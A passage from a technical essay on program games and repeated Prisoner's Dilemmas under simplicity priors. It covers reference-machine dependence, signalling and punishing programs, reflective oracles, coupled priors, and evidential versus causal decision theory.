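Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the reference machine must fail, because we can always rename the objects that the strings describe. Suppose a second machine is identical to the first except that it prints CooperateBot's source code whenever the first would print the protector's, and vice versa. In the worked example, this machine gives CooperateBot 32 units and the protector 1,024, so FairBot beats both PrudentBot and DefectBot. Averaging the two machines equally gives CooperateBot and the protector 528 units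 each. FairBot and PrudentBot then tie, and any unequal average favours one of them.

Renaming is harder to justify in a program game than in Müller's examples from physics, where the encoding is only a convention. The game's rules fix what each program's source code does, so a machine that swaps two programs is odd. This is a reason to use the game's own language, but it relies on a judgement about naturalness rather than on averaging.

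### Conclusions that hold on every machine

The strictest policy is to accept only conclusions that hold for every reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this policy for a theory of physics based on algorithmic probability, and counts a claim as a prediction only if it doesn't depend on the machine.

This policy gives a designer no way to rank two programs that always halt, because one rigged machine makes the first program the best submission and another makes the second the best. In the five-program field, PrudentBot stayed ahead of DefectBot on every machine only because the field left out all the counterparts that would reverse their order.

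Rules stated in terms of the weights, such as the thresholds in the worked example, remain valid when the reference machine changes. But the designer still has to find out what the weights are.

Some guarantees about prediction also hold when the reference machine changes, though they can become very weak. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* considers a predictor trained under one machine's prior and tested under another's. The error bound keeps the same form, but the training error in it is multiplied by up to 4^c, where c is the difference between the machines in bits. If they differ by 14 bits, 4^c is about 268 million.

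A designer can also set a weaker requirement, that a ranking hold on every machine within b bits of a preferred one. The safety margin makes this easy to check. Meulemans and colleagues prove a result that does hold on every machine. It concerns how an agent's own behaviour bears on its beliefs about others, and it challenges the assumption that the designer's choice and the counterpart are independent.

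## Repeated games in which every program has some probability

Repeated play can provide evidence that a designer lacks in a single game. If two players meet repeatedly and see each other's past actions but no code, each can test the other and use early moves to show what kind of program is playing. In economists' models of this situation, each player is almost certainly a payoff maximizer but has a small chance of being a program drawn from some prior.

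This setting appeals to a designer because the exact weights might not matter. If cooperation follows whenever every program has some positive probability, the designer doesn't need to choose a reference machine.

### From one unusual type to many

When two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, and each is certain that the other maximizes payoff, they defect throughout. Defection is best in the last round, so nothing in the round before can influence it, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, add a small chance that one player can only play tit-for-tat. A payoff maximizer in that position now gains by imitating tit-for-tat, because one unprovoked defection would give the game away and end cooperation for good. With the payoffs used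 here and a 1% chance of tit-for-tat, their bound confines all defection to the last 803 rounds, however long the game is. (This holds for equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, and they say the bound is loose.)

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, admired this result but pointed out that tit-for-tat is one of its assumptions as well as its conclusion. They wanted cooperation to emerge from a broad mixture of programs that nobody had picked for the purpose, so they turned from the Prisoner's Dilemma to common-interest games, in which one payoff pair is strictly better for both players than every other. Even in these games, players can get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for both, and repeating the game doesn't remove it.

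The mixture contains programs that remember only a fixed number of the other player's latest moves, and it has to include every program that plays one action forever. If each player has a small chance of being such a program and the game is long enough, every equilibrium in which neither player randomizes gives both players close to the best payoff. In outline, a player stuck in a bad equilibrium can pretend to be the program that always plays the cooperative action. The other player becomes convinced that it is facing a program, experiments to find out which one, and ends up cooperating.

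A player can safely experiment only if the other player's program will forget the experiment. In Aumann and Sorin's counterexample, the players earn 3 each from the best pair of actions and 2 each from the second-best, and both always choose the second-best. If the first player switches permanently to the best action, the second gets 1 per round by not switching, and would get 3 by following if the first player's program is harmless and keeps playing the best action. But a vindictive program would also play the best action until the second player followed, then hold that player to 0 forever. If the vindictive program is more than twice as likely as the harmless one, the expected payoff from following is less than 1 per round, so the second player doesn't follow and the first has no reason to switch.

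Aumann and Sorin report an early conjecture that limiting the programs' complexity would be enough for cooperation. The vindictive program is a counterexample, since it needs only two states to remember whether one event has happened. A simplicity prior gives such a program relatively high weight, so the theorem on bounded recall doesn't cover that prior.

### Signalling by elimination

Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, removed the limit on memory. Players can use any program, and the prior can include any program. The game goes on forever and players care only about their long-run average payoff, which a bad start of any finite length doesn't affect. They proved that as the chance of a random program shrinks, every equilibrium payoff approaches the best pair, provided the prior satisfies some computability conditions and contains a certain set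 of programs.

One example is the following common-interest game from *Cooperation and Punishment* (Evans and Thomas, 2000), with the actions renamed.

| | High | Low | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Punish** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

High is the cooperative action. A player who chooses Punish holds the other to a payoff of 0, whatever the other does. Two players who always choose Low get 2 each, and this can be an equilibrium of the repeated game without random programs.

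Anderlini and Sabourian's idea is that a player can escape by using a signalling program, which proves that it is not any of the likely uncooperative programs. A program counts as uncooperative here if some course of play would lead it to choose High and later choose something else. Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, spell out the construction:

1. For one round, the signalling program acts differently from the program that the player would use in equilibrium. The other player learns that this is not the usual opponent.
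2. It lists the uncooperative programs in the prior until the combined weight of those not yet listed, the tail, is small compared with its own weight.
3. In each of the following rounds it takes the next program on the list, simulates what that program would do after the moves so far, and does something else. It also avoids High. With three actions, there is always one left.
4. When it reaches the end of the list, it plays High forever.

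Avoiding High during the third step makes the first High a clear marker. Any program that could still be playing and is not in the tail will keep choosing High once it has chosen it. In a game with only two actions, the program can signal in every other round and mark the end by cooperating twice in a row.

Bayes' rule shows how convincing the signal is. Suppose the signalling program has a prior probability of 0.001 and the tail has 0.0001. By the end of the list, the other player has ruled out everything uncooperative except the tail, so the probability of facing a program that will always play High is at least

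0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

The small chance that the opponent is a random program multiplies both numbers, so it cancels. Playing High from then on earns the other player at least 0.91 × 3, or about 2.73 per round. Never playing High earns at most 1 against a program that always plays High and at most 3 against the tail, for an average of at most about 1.18. A longer list with a tail of 0.00001 raises the probability from 0.91 to 0.99.

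A player can therefore get close to 3 by submitting the signalling program. The player's equilibrium program must do at least as well, so both players get close to 3, because in this game neither can average nearly 3 unless the other does too. The players don't have to reach an agreement, and they might never send the signal in equilibrium, because the argument only requires that one of them could.

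### How a program finds its own probability

The second step seems circular. The signalling program needs its own prior probability to determine when the tail is small enough, but that probability depends on the program's text, which isn't fixed until the program is written.

The recursion theorem removes the circularity. It guarantees, roughly, that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. CliqueBot used a special case of this when it compared the counterpart's text with its own. The signalling program obtains its own text in the same way, looks up the probability the prior assigns to that text, and works out how long the list must be.

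The procedure also needs a description of the prior and a target precision, so each prior calls for a different signalling program. Anderlini and Sabourian require the prior to contain the signalling programs for every admissible prior and every level of precision. Some of these programs never produce an answer, because they are built for inputs that don't describe a valid prior. The theorem treats such a program as losing the game, and any legal way of playing is a best reply to it.

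The same technique works for a game played only once if the players can first exchange messages. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, lets a suitable message take the place of the early moves. Players in larger groups can signal in turn, and each signal makes it worthwhile for the next player to follow. But this relies on the players' types being independent. If, under the prior, probably only one of three players is cooperative, the second player's signal undoes the first's because it is evidence that the first is not cooperative.

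### The punishing double

Evans and Thomas found a weakness in the idea of signalling. For any program X and any expected behaviour of the other player, X has a punishing double, which acts exactly as X does until the other player first departs from that behaviour, then punishes forever. As long as the other player behaves as expected, nothing X does can distinguish it from its double.

In the example, suppose each player chooses Low until the other chooses something else, and then chooses Punish forever. If one player sends the full signal and settles on High, the other is already punishing and gets 1 per round. Changing to High would earn the other player 3 per round against the original signalling program but 0 against its double, which acts differently once the other player stops punishing. If the double is nine times as likely as the original, changing to High would earn an expected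 0.3 per round, so the other player keeps punishing. The signaller then gets 0 per round instead of the 2 it would have got by staying with Low.

The first theorem in Evans and Thomas's paper generalizes this. They call a set of strategies draconian if it contains strategies that would punish some opponent in 100% of rounds, or in a share arbitrarily close to 100%. A strategy that skips the punishment every tenth round reaches only 90%. If a set isn't draconian, then for almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above a certain floor, there is a prior that includes the whole set and has an equilibrium with approximately those payoffs. The floor in the example is 0, so the players could end up with 0.1 each, however many cooperative programs the prior includes.

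### One program that is enough

Punishment can also produce cooperation. Evans and Thomas describe a program that plays High until the other player fails to. If the failure comes in round t, the program punishes for just long enough to push the other player's average payoff below 1/t, then returns to High. In the example, a failure in round 10 leads to 291 rounds of punishment, and a failure in round 100 leads to 29,901.

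A player who never learns to cooperate with this program averages 0 in the long run, so experimenting is worthwhile even when it is very unlikely to succeed. If the other player believes that nearly all the programs consistent with the history so far are punishing doubles, and gives the forgiving program only a one-in-a-billion chance, switching to High for good is still worth about three billionths per round, which is more than 0. So in any equilibrium, the other player must eventually cooperate with this program, and a player can secure nearly the best payoff by imitating it. If each player has a 1% chance of being a random program, imitation guarantees 0.99 × 3, or 2.97.

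This is the second theorem. It requires the prior to give some positive weight, however small, to one such program. It also assumes that randomizing wouldn't let a player punish more severely, which is true in the example. The program in the theorem punishes failures to cooperate and always gives the other player a way to return to cooperation. The doubles punish just as severely, but they do so in response to attempts to cooperate.

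The proof depends on unlimited patience, because the punishments grow so quickly that a player who discounts later rounds even slightly would soon stop caring how they end. Evans and Thomas say that a player who is patient relative to the other can still get close to the best payoff, though the other may get less. They leave open the case where both players discount the future equally.

### Why the two results don't contradict each other

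Anderlini and Sabourian's required programs are not draconian, so the first theorem seems to contradict theirs. A signalling program's double is uncooperative because it can play High and later punish. The signalling program should therefore have listed this double, simulated it and acted differently.

In the priors that Evans and Thomas construct, the double is more likely than the signalling program, so the tail can't become small until the signalling program has accounted for the double. The signalling program simulates the double to predict its next move, but the double chooses that move by running the signalling program, so the simulation never ends and neither program ever moves.

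Such a double answers after some histories and not after others. If the other player has already departed from the expected behaviour, it punishes without further calculation, and otherwise it runs forever. Anderlini and Sabourian's conditions exclude it. Evans and Thomas number the conditions as follows:

- **AS1:** A program can list all the programs in the prior along with their probabilities.
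- **AS2:** A program can calculate the total probability of the uncooperative programs as accurately as desired.
- **AS3:** Each program in the prior either answers after every history or never answers.

AS1 alone doesn't exclude the doubles, because turning a program into its double is a mechanical change, and a prior with doubles added is as computable as the original. AS2 doesn't exclude them either, because if every double plays High once before it starts punishing, all of them certainly count as uncooperative and their total weight is easy to calculate. Evans and Thomas conclude that the earlier result depends on AS3 combined with AS2. They object that a player who may suspect the opponent of being X should also be allowed to suspect X's double, whose code is only slightly different.

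Anderlini and Sabourian (1999), in *Cooperation and non-halting strategies*, called an earlier version of this criticism misleading. They changed their model to allow programs that answer only after some histories, and again found that only the cooperative equilibria survive. Evans and Thomas argue against repairs of this kind in general, because any new condition must accept some prior but reject the same prior once someone mechanically adds the doubles. Such a condition is hard to justify as a description of reasonable beliefs, especially for a designer who has already adopted a simplicity prior, because that prior already determines which programs are included.

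### Whether a Solomonoff prior qualifies

None of the papers discussed here applies its theorems to the Solomonoff prior, but the conditions are easy to check. It fails all three.

This prior fails AS1 because a program can only approximate the prior's weights from below and cannot compute how far short its estimates fall. This does little harm for the signalling program's own weight, since any description of its text gives a lower bound. The problem is the tail, because the program needs an upper bound on the total weight of everything it hasn't listed.

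AS2 would supply that limit, but it fails even for the simpler prior that gives each self-delimiting program text of n bits the weight 2^(−n), which does satisfy AS1. Suppose we could calculate the total weight of the uncooperative programs. We could then run all programs on all histories, listing each program we found to be uncooperative, until the weight of the unlisted ones fell below 2^(−n). Every uncooperative program of n bits or fewer would then be on the list. This would let us decide, for every program, whether it could ever stop cooperating, which no algorithm can do. With the Solomonoff prior, knowing the total would give an upper limit on each uncooperative program's weight, and those weights would become computable, which they are not.

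AS3 fails because the prior contains every program, including those that get stuck only after certain histories. If a time limit forces every program to answer, the prior can't contain the set of programs that Anderlini and Sabourian require, so AS2 fails as before and the signalling argument still fails.

The doubles are less threatening under a simplicity prior than under the priors that Evans and Thomas construct. A double needs extra code to describe the expected behaviour and the punishment. If that takes 20 bits, the double is about a millionth as likely as the original, and a player who sees the signal should try High.

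A reference machine can reverse this, however. Suppose the machine prints the double of a program when its input starts with 0, prints the program itself when the input starts with 111, and otherwise runs forever. Doubles are then about four times as likely as originals. Trying High against a signaller is worth about 0.6 per round, which is less than the 1 from punishing. (This machine is an original construction, like the rigged machines of the previous section.)

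Even on this machine, the prior contains the forgiving program from Evans and Thomas's second theorem. It is a short, computable program that always answers, so every Solomonoff prior gives it positive weight. The theorem therefore applies if we keep only the programs that always answer. On every reference machine, any equilibrium of a common-interest game with unlimited patience is then close to the best outcome. The prior does force cooperation here, although in a different way from the one Anderlini and Sabourian had in mind. But the theorem doesn't show that a game with this particular prior has an equilibrium.

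This independence from the machine also depends on the assumption that players have unlimited patience. If the forgiving program takes 200 bits, its weight is about 6 × 10^(−61), and it changes behaviour only because the alternative is worth exactly 0 in the long run. Once players discount the future, a chance that small may not justify the payoff lost by experimenting. The relative weights of programs and their doubles, and the choice of machine, can then affect the outcome again.

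### What changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a common-interest game, because a player does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with one. A little uncertainty can still lead to cooperation, as in the tit-for-tat result, but Kreps and colleagues found that this depends on the kind of uncertainty. In their second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. There is then an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both players defect throughout.

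Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that an unusual type, chosen to suit the outcome, can support essentially every outcome that an infinitely repeated game allows, even if the type's probability is arbitrarily small. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means every feasible pair of average payoffs above 1, including the lopsided split from the first section, with 1.2 for the player who always cooperates and 2.4 for the other. The unusual type that supports this split follows its part of the pattern until somebody departs from it, and then defects forever. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that we can still argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the type behind it is. A simplicity prior is one way to judge this, and it would favour plain mutual cooperation over the lopsided pattern, which takes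 longer to describe.

But a simplicity prior contains all these types at once, which causes a new problem. For example, it includes a program that plays for the lopsided split, in which the program cooperates in three rounds out of five and the other player always cooperates. After each failure, the program defects until the other player's average is almost down to 1, then tries the split again. The proof of Evans and Thomas's second theorem also applies to this program. A player who keeps resisting it averages 1, and one who gives in averages 1.2, so with unlimited patience, giving in is worthwhile even if the chance of facing this program is tiny.

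Either player can therefore guarantee a payoff of nearly 2.4 by imitating the insistent program. If both players' priors contain it and each has a 1% chance of being a random program, each must get at least 2.37 in any equilibrium. Together they would get at least 4.74, but their combined payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't exceed 4, so the game has no equilibrium, even if the players can randomize. This extension is original, and it uses the same assumption of unlimited patience that made the result for common-interest games so strong.

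Aumann and Sorin found a similar conflict in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each player can pretend to be a program that insists on its own favourite. Aumann and Sorin show that no equilibrium without randomization exists when the game is long and the mixture of forgetful programs is rich enough. They conjecture, "with some trepidation", that the same is true of every game in which no single outcome is best for both players, which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma.

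With a fixed number of rounds, an equilibrium always exists, because each player has only finitely many ways to play. But the weights then matter again, because an insistent program can win concessions only if it is probable enough to be worth testing in the remaining rounds, and its probability depends on its length.

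## When the reasoner is one of the programs it reasons about

In the repeated games above, a payoff maximizer faces a small chance of meeting a program, but the prior over programs doesn't have to include the maximizer. A designer who expects to meet another designer needs a prior that also covers counterparts who reason from a prior. It isn't obvious that such a prior exists, because the best way to play against every program may not be a program. The designer's choice may also be evidence about what a similar reasoner has chosen, so treating the two choices as independent may be a mistake.

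### Best replies that no program can compute

Most economists who modelled players as machines used finite automata. Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but finding it can require a more powerful machine. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that using Turing machines, which can carry out any algorithm, doesn't solve this problem. In a large class of discounted repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

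The following is an original sketch. The counterpart treats the player's move in the nth of certain rounds as an answer to which digit program n prints, with cooperation meaning 0 and defection meaning 1. Suppose the counterpart's later moves make both answers equally good for the player, apart from one penalty. After every round, the counterpart runs program n for a few more steps, and if the program ever prints the digit the player didn't choose, the counterpart defects once when it would otherwise have cooperated. Each move takes a finite amount of computation, so the counterpart is computable.

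A best reply exists, but no program can implement it. Suppose some program B were a best reply. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that finds its own number n, computes B's answer to question n, and prints the other digit. B then incurs a penalty that the other answer would have avoided, so B isn't a best reply.

Discounting makes a nearly best reply much easier to find. Penalties in the distant future count for almost nothing, so a program that looks far enough ahead can make its loss as small as we like.

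The problem is worse with a prior over all programs. AIXI plans with the Solomonoff mixture over computable environments. A program can approximate this mixture from below, but no program can approximate AIXI that way. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's prior, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that the first one's predictions may then never converge to the truth.

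The one-shot program game has a milder form of this problem. The Solomonoff prior gives every submission some weight, even one the other designer found by a method no program could follow. But in a repeated game, an agent that keeps reasoning as it plays follows a rule for choosing an endless series of moves, and the prior may not contain that rule.

### Why adding the missing strategy doesn't help

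A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. The term comes from Kalai and Lehrer, who proved in 1993 that Bayesian players whose priors meet this condition in a repeated game learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that class.

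Adding the missing strategies can create new gaps. Suppose agent 2's list of possible strategies leaves out agent 1's best reply. Agent 2 adds it and gives it some weight, which changes agent 2's beliefs and so perhaps its best reply, which may now be missing from agent 1's list. If agent 1 adds that strategy, its own best reply can change, leaving agent 2's list incomplete again.

In this original example, two agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each has a list of programs the other might be running, and expects the other to play grim trigger. The best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, but neither list includes a program that does this. Both agents then add a version of grim trigger that always defects in round 100, and give it 99% of the weight. The best reply is now to start defecting in round 99, which isn't on the lists either. If every new entry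 gets 99% of the weight, the lists grow until they include a version for every round in which defection could start.

The process stops there because these 101 strategies contain a best reply to every mixture over them. But the class leaves out almost every other program, including tit-for-tat. A Nash equilibrium gives an even smaller solution, in which each player's class contains only the strategy that player uses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had found a grain of truth only for small classes and had produced several impossibility results for larger ones.

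### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

One solution is to let programs consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A standard oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because it covers only programs that don't use it. An agent that uses this oracle would need a stronger one to predict another agent that uses it, and so on without end.

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this hierarchy. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether a machine outputs 1 on a certain input with probability greater than p. That machine may use the same oracle.

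Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can consistently answer every question of the form "Is this program's probability of outputting 1 greater than p?", even when the program consults the oracle about itself. This is possible because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

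In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to agents that learn. They considered all environments that a machine with such an oracle can implement. In Leike's version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, if a program can approximate the prior over this class from below, a machine with the oracle can play the best policy for that prior. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

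Wyeth and colleagues (who include Leike and Taylor) explain that the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That paper concentrated on unknown games and on agents that use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. In their new paper, they construct a class of strategies that contains every computable one and a best reply to every reasonable prior over the class. Bayesian players who know the repeated game converge to approximate Nash equilibria, as do players who use Thompson sampling in an unknown game.

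All the strategies in this solution can be limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, although there may be no way to tell how close the latest guess is. A program can therefore approximate the oracle, but nobody could rely on such a program in a game with a deadline.

None of this makes the players cooperate. Wyeth and colleagues assume that each player thinks the others' strategies are independent draws from the class, and under that assumption the players converge to Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who care only about the current round will both defect. If they are patient, many equilibria are possible, and predicting each other correctly doesn't determine which one they reach.

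### What the agents have to share

Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about a single Solomonoff-style mixture over all machines that can consult the oracle, rather than about individual machines. The agents use this mixture to predict, so each one predicts a world containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior.

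The two approaches compare as follows.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the oracle | Is this machine's chance of outputting 1 above p? | Is the mixture's probability for the next bit above p? |
| Machines that never answer | The oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | Their missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents have the same prior |
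| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | Looks a finite number of steps ahead, which can grow over time |
| Shared by all agents | The oracle | The oracle and the prior |

Planning is limited because a machine may consult the inductor's oracle only a bounded number of times for each bit it outputs. Agents that look further and further ahead still converge to the kind of equilibrium described below, but agents with a fixed horizon can fail to, as in the up-and-down example in the section on reference machines.

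The shared oracle is the most demanding assumption. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the agents a kind of "precomputed consistency". There can be several consistent sets of mutual predictions, and Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting one that all players know. Two designers who work separately have no shared oracle. Agreeing on one in advance would be much like agreeing on the exact text of CliqueBot, except that nobody can write the oracle down. Meulemans and colleagues leave consistent prediction without a shared oracle to future work, and they don't know whether a given prior allows more than one reflective universal inductor.

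### Drawing the two programs together

So far, the prior over counterparts hasn't depended on the designer's own program. The alternative is to put a prior on the pair. If w(p, q) is the joint weight of the designer's program p and the counterpart q, the counterpart's probability given p is w(p, q)/w(p). This equals w(q) for every p only when w(p, q) = w(p) · w(q) for all p and q. Otherwise the prior is coupled, and the designer learns something about q by choosing p.

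Meulemans and colleagues build their agents around such priors. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and updates them on what it observes. Theirs has beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its environment, and also updates them on its own actions. If the prior isn't coupled, the two kinds of agent behave identically.

They expect coupling in practice because two agents may have a common origin, as when both run on the same underlying AI model, or may have separately arrived at similar solutions to similar problems.

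The strength of the coupling for one pair is the logarithm of w(p, q)/[w(p) · w(q)]. Under a Solomonoff prior this is roughly

K(p) + K(q) − K(p, q),

plus a constant that depends on the prior. It measures how many bits we save by describing the two programs together. Suppose each program takes 100 bits to describe, and the pair takes 110 because the programs share most of their code. The saving is 90 bits. The joint prior therefore makes this pair about 2^90, or 10^27, times as likely as two independent draws would.

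The saving also lowers the guaranteed limit on prediction error. If the pair's weight is 2^(−110), the joint predictor's total expected error over any number of rounds is at most 110 bits, compared with at most 200 bits for separate priors. These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues mention cases in which a strongly coupled prior predicts no better than its uncoupled version.

### Coupling on every reference machine

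Very little in the section on reference machines holds for all of them, but Theorem 5.36 of Meulemans and colleagues does. For every universal machine, program encoding, oracle and number of bits s, there are an agent and an environment whose coupling under the Solomonoff prior is greater than s, provided the agent has at least two possible actions and two possible observations.

If an agent and its environment are both built around the same long program that has no shorter description, each is about as complex as that program, and so is the pair. Describing them together therefore saves about the length of the program compared with describing them separately. This saving grows without limit as the shared program gets longer, whereas switching to another reference machine changes it by at most a constant.

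The prior adds up the weights of all machines that behave the same way, and some of these might not contain the shared part. The full proof therefore uses a family of agents and environments whose behaviour reveals the shared part, so any machine with this behaviour must contain the same information. Meulemans and colleagues call this family contrived. They also prove a more general version for any two program templates that use the same subroutines, provided we can recover the subroutines from the finished programs' behaviour and there are infinitely many suitable pairs.

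The theorem doesn't establish how strong the coupling is for the programs a designer cares about. The saving can't be much larger than the length of the shorter program, because describing a pair takes at least about as many bits as describing either member. For the 10-bit FairBot in the worked example, the saving is at most about 10 bits, and changing the reference machine can easily alter a number that small.

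Two programs can also produce a large saving when they act in opposite ways. "Do the opposite of program X" is a short addition to X, so X and its opposite compress together almost as well as X and a copy of X. Meulemans and colleagues note that their measure could in principle reflect dissimilarity as well as similarity.

Suppose a pair of copies takes 110 bits and a pair of opposites takes 115. Copies are then 32 times as likely as opposites, and if these are the only two possibilities, the chance that the two programs act alike is 32/33, or 97%. On a machine that makes the opposites two bits shorter than the copies, that chance is 1/5. The prior is coupled without bound on both machines, but a cooperator should expect cooperation on the first and defection on the second.

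### How likely a match has to be

Suppose a player believes that the counterpart will choose the same action with probability m, whichever action that is. With the payoffs used here, cooperating earns 2 if the actions match and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2m. Defecting earns 1 if they match and 3 otherwise, which gives 3 − 2m. Cooperation is worth more when

2m > 3 − 2m, or m > 3/4.

The chance of a match may also depend on the action. In general, cooperating has the higher conditional expectation when it raises the counterpart's probability of cooperating by more than 1/2.

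Meulemans and colleagues use a simple coupled prior to show how this works. With probability α the counterpart is an exact copy, and otherwise it is an independent draw. A copy always does the same as the player, while an independent draw is no more likely to cooperate if the player does. Cooperation is therefore better in a single game when α is above 1/2. (If an independent counterpart cooperates half the time, this is the same condition as before, since 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.)

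In their example, two agents with this prior play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. They are in fact identical, though neither knows it. If α is below 1/2, both start by defecting. Each round in which they do the same thing is further evidence that they are copies. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the counterpart is a copy are

α : (1 − α) · d(k),

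where d(k) is the prior probability that an independently drawn strategy would have defected in all k rounds. The agents switch to cooperation once these odds are better than even, and then cooperate forever.

But the agents may never reach that point, because d(k) can't fall below the weight of the strategies that always defect. In the worked example, DefectBot alone had 48.8%. If we use that as the limit of d(k), α has to be above about 33% for the agents ever to cooperate. With a lower α, they keep defecting, since a simple defector would also have produced a long run of defection.

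Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α because two identical agents take about half as many bits to describe as two different agents of similar complexity. This compares one identical pair with one different pair, but α depends on the total weight of the many different agents that could be the counterpart. For a given first program, the weights of all possible second programs add up to at most 1, however long the programs are. The size of α therefore depends on how many bits the machine needs for "use the same program again" compared with "read another program".

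If both instructions are equally long, α is at least 1/2. If the copying instruction is five bits longer, α can be as low as 1/33, or about 3%. So the theorem holds on every reference machine, but the value of α, which determines the choice between cooperation and defection, depends on the machine.

### Coupling when programs can read each other

The agents in that example can't see each other's code. In a program game, a submission can check whether it faces a copy, so it doesn't have to take the risk of cooperating with a defector. With the same prior, the value of submitting p becomes

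α · u(p, p) + (1 − α) · V(p),

where u(p, p) is what p earns against its own copy and V(p) is its average payoff against an independent counterpart.

The following thresholds are an original calculation for the worked example's five-program field. DefectBot earns 1 against a copy of itself, and each of the other submissions shown earns 2 against its own copy.

| Submission | Chance of a copy needed to beat DefectBot |
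|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 48.8% |
| FairBot | 31.7% |
| PrudentBot | None, since it is already ahead |

PrudentBot's lead in that field was only 0.008, and adding the inverted FairBot put DefectBot ahead by about 0.007. PrudentBot scores 1 more against a copy of itself than DefectBot does against its own copy, so a 0.7% chance of meeting a copy is enough to restore PrudentBot's lead. Even the machine with the long copying instruction exceeds that, at 3%. A small amount of coupling can therefore matter far more to programs that read code than to players who must cooperate blindly.

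However, the chance of meeting an exact copy doesn't affect whether PrudentBot or CliqueBot ranks higher, because each earns 2 against its own copy.

### Evidence and causes

A causal decision theorist would reject this calculation, because they judge an action by what it causes, and choosing a program doesn't change which program the other designer has chosen. If the players can't read each other's code, defecting earns 1 more whatever the counterpart does, so a causal decision theorist would defect even against a known copy. Meulemans and colleagues instead adopt evidential decision theory, in which the value of an action is the payoff the player should expect on learning that they had taken it. Against a known copy, that value is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

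In a program game, the two theories disagree only about α. A counterpart that reads the submission reacts to it, so a causal decision theorist also counts the cooperation that PrudentBot gets from FairBot. In the five-program field, both theories favour PrudentBot. With the inverted FairBot added and a 3% chance of a copy, the evidential designer still ranks PrudentBot first among those five submissions, but the causal designer ranks DefectBot first.

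Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent outside the system it acts on. An agent inside the universe decides through processes that are part of that universe, and no outside force changes them. If it treated its decision as an outside intervention, it would throw away good evidence about similar agents, and so make worse predictions and end up in mutual defection with its copies.

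This is a good argument about prediction, but it doesn't settle what to choose. A causal decision theorist can agree that cooperators usually meet cooperators and still say that each of them would have earned more by defecting. The paper's theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they assume an evidential definition of a best reply. The paper adopts this definition because it opens new routes to cooperation and because current AI models also predict by conditional probabilities.

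Cooperation reveals little about an agent's reasoning, as one of the paper's examples shows. In it, an ordinary agent believes that its environment may copy its actions. With the same α, it comes to cooperate just as the evidential agent does. It thinks that cooperating causes the counterpart to cooperate, which is false because the counterpart is a separate player. Meulemans and colleagues consider the belief in a copying environment harder to justify by simplicity than the belief in an identical agent.

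If players can observe how similar they are, similarity can also support cooperation without any dispute about decision theory. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a policy that receives a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. A policy might cooperate only when the measured difference is at most some threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, and the measure is the gap between the thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, both policies always cooperate.

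A player who lowers their threshold to 0.9 cooperates 80% of the time. This creates a gap of 0.1 between the policies, so the other player's cooperation falls to 90%. With the payoffs used here, the player who made the change earns 1 − 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 2, the same as before, and so gains nothing by switching. A causal decision theorist would take the other player's reduced cooperation into account, because the change causes it. The resulting cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A designer who has only a prior belief that the policies are similar receives no signal of the gap between them.

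### Equilibria that depend on beliefs

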